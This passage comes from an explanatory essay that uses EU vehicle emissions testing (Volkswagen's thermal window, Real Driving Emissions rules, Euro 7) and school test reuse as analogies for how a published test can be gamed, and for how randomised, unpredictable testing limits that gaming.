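Manufacturers could get a similar result without recognising a particular test cycle. After the scandal, Volkswagen updated the software in some European cars so that one of the main controls on nitrogen oxides worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C. The laboratory test was run well within that range, but temperatures in Germany and Austria are outside it for much of the year. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a "thermal window" was a defeat device, and that protecting the engine couldn't justify a device that would operate for most of the year under normal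 conditions.

### A different road every time

Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have also had to pass a test called Real Driving Emissions. The tester fits portable equipment to the exhaust and drives on public roads. Traffic, weather and the choice of route make each trip different, but the trip has to stay within published limits. The main ones under Euro 6 were:

| | Normal range | Extended range |
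|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 30 °C | −7 to 35 °C |
| Altitude | Up to 700 m | Up to 1,300 m |
| Length of trip | 90 to 120 minutes | – |
| Type of road | About a third each of city, country and motorway driving | – |

Other rules exclude driving that is too aggressive or too gentle. In AI testing terms, the generator is public and each draw is fresh. Even a manufacturer that has practised on a thousand routes can't store one distance curve that fits them all.

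The first version allowed a diesel car to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, or 168 mg/km. That margin covered uncertainty in the portable equipment and gave manufacturers time to adapt. The EU lowered this multiple to 1.43 from 2020 and to 1.1, or 88 mg/km, for new types from September 2023.

Suarez-Bertoa, Valverde and colleagues (2019) tested 19 cars in *On-road emissions of passenger cars beyond the boundary conditions of the real-driving emissions test*. The newest diesels met the 168 mg/km allowance for nitrogen oxides on regular trips, while earlier Euro 6 diesels in Germany had averaged 507 mg/km. The researchers also drove outside the permitted conditions, and carbon monoxide emissions were up to 7.5 times higher in more dynamic driving. Testers had to measure carbon monoxide, but no limit applied to it on the road, so manufacturers had less reason to control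 it there.

The rules were also more lenient in the extended range, because the tester divided emissions from any part of a trip that fell there by 1.6 before scoring them. A car could therefore emit noticeably more at −5 °C than at 5 °C and still pass.

A diesel's particle filter has to burn off its soot from time to time, and the limit on the number of particles didn't apply to an official test in which this happened. In tests that the campaign group Transport & Environment published in 2020, two new diesel models exceeded that limit by 32% to 115% on trips when the filter cleaned itself.

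The EU's next standard, Euro 7, applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. The final law largely kept the Euro 6 exhaust limits and test conditions for cars, although the Commission had proposed wider on-road conditions. Euro 7 counts smaller particles than before, adds limits on particles from brakes, and requires cars to meet the exhaust limits for longer. It also requires equipment that monitors a car's emissions during normal use. If the authorities can also see those emissions, a manufacturer who knows every detail of the official road test will gain less from tuning the car to it.

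### Separating knowledge from everything else

Vehicle emissions tests provide the clearest proof of tuning to a test. Researchers measured the same car on and off the laboratory rollers, and later found the instructions for this tuning in its software. Because the car was the same, technology, law and the price of fuel can't explain the difference in emissions. In 2016, German investigators repeated the laboratory cycle with small changes, such as a warm engine or a slightly higher speed. Some models emitted much more, even though the driving was hardly more demanding.

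It is harder to say how much of the improvement after the change to on-road testing came from unpredictability. The laboratory limit for diesels stayed at 80 mg/km, so a stricter laboratory limit can't explain it. But the change came just after the Volkswagen scandal, while manufacturers were paying billions in penalties, cities were planning to ban older diesels, and better exhaust treatment was spreading. A 2018 law also let the Commission fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. The on-road test covered a much wider range of driving as well as making the exact trip unpredictable. To separate those two effects, regulators would have had to approve some models on one long, varied route published in advance, and others on fresh routes of the same kind.

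In schools, no software records what a teacher intended, and a lower score on a second test can have several causes. The 1991 study partly addresses this problem with the parallel form, which kept the format and changed the questions. The national trends cover far more pupils but separate the possible causes much less well, because states changed their tests, standards and penalties at different times. Berlin's reused questions come closest to isolating knowledge of the test, because the school changed its disclosure policy and kept the questions the same, but they measure the effect of knowing the items rather than the distribution. Neither schools nor carmakers provide a case in which an evaluator published the distribution for one group, hid it from another and kept the rewards equal.
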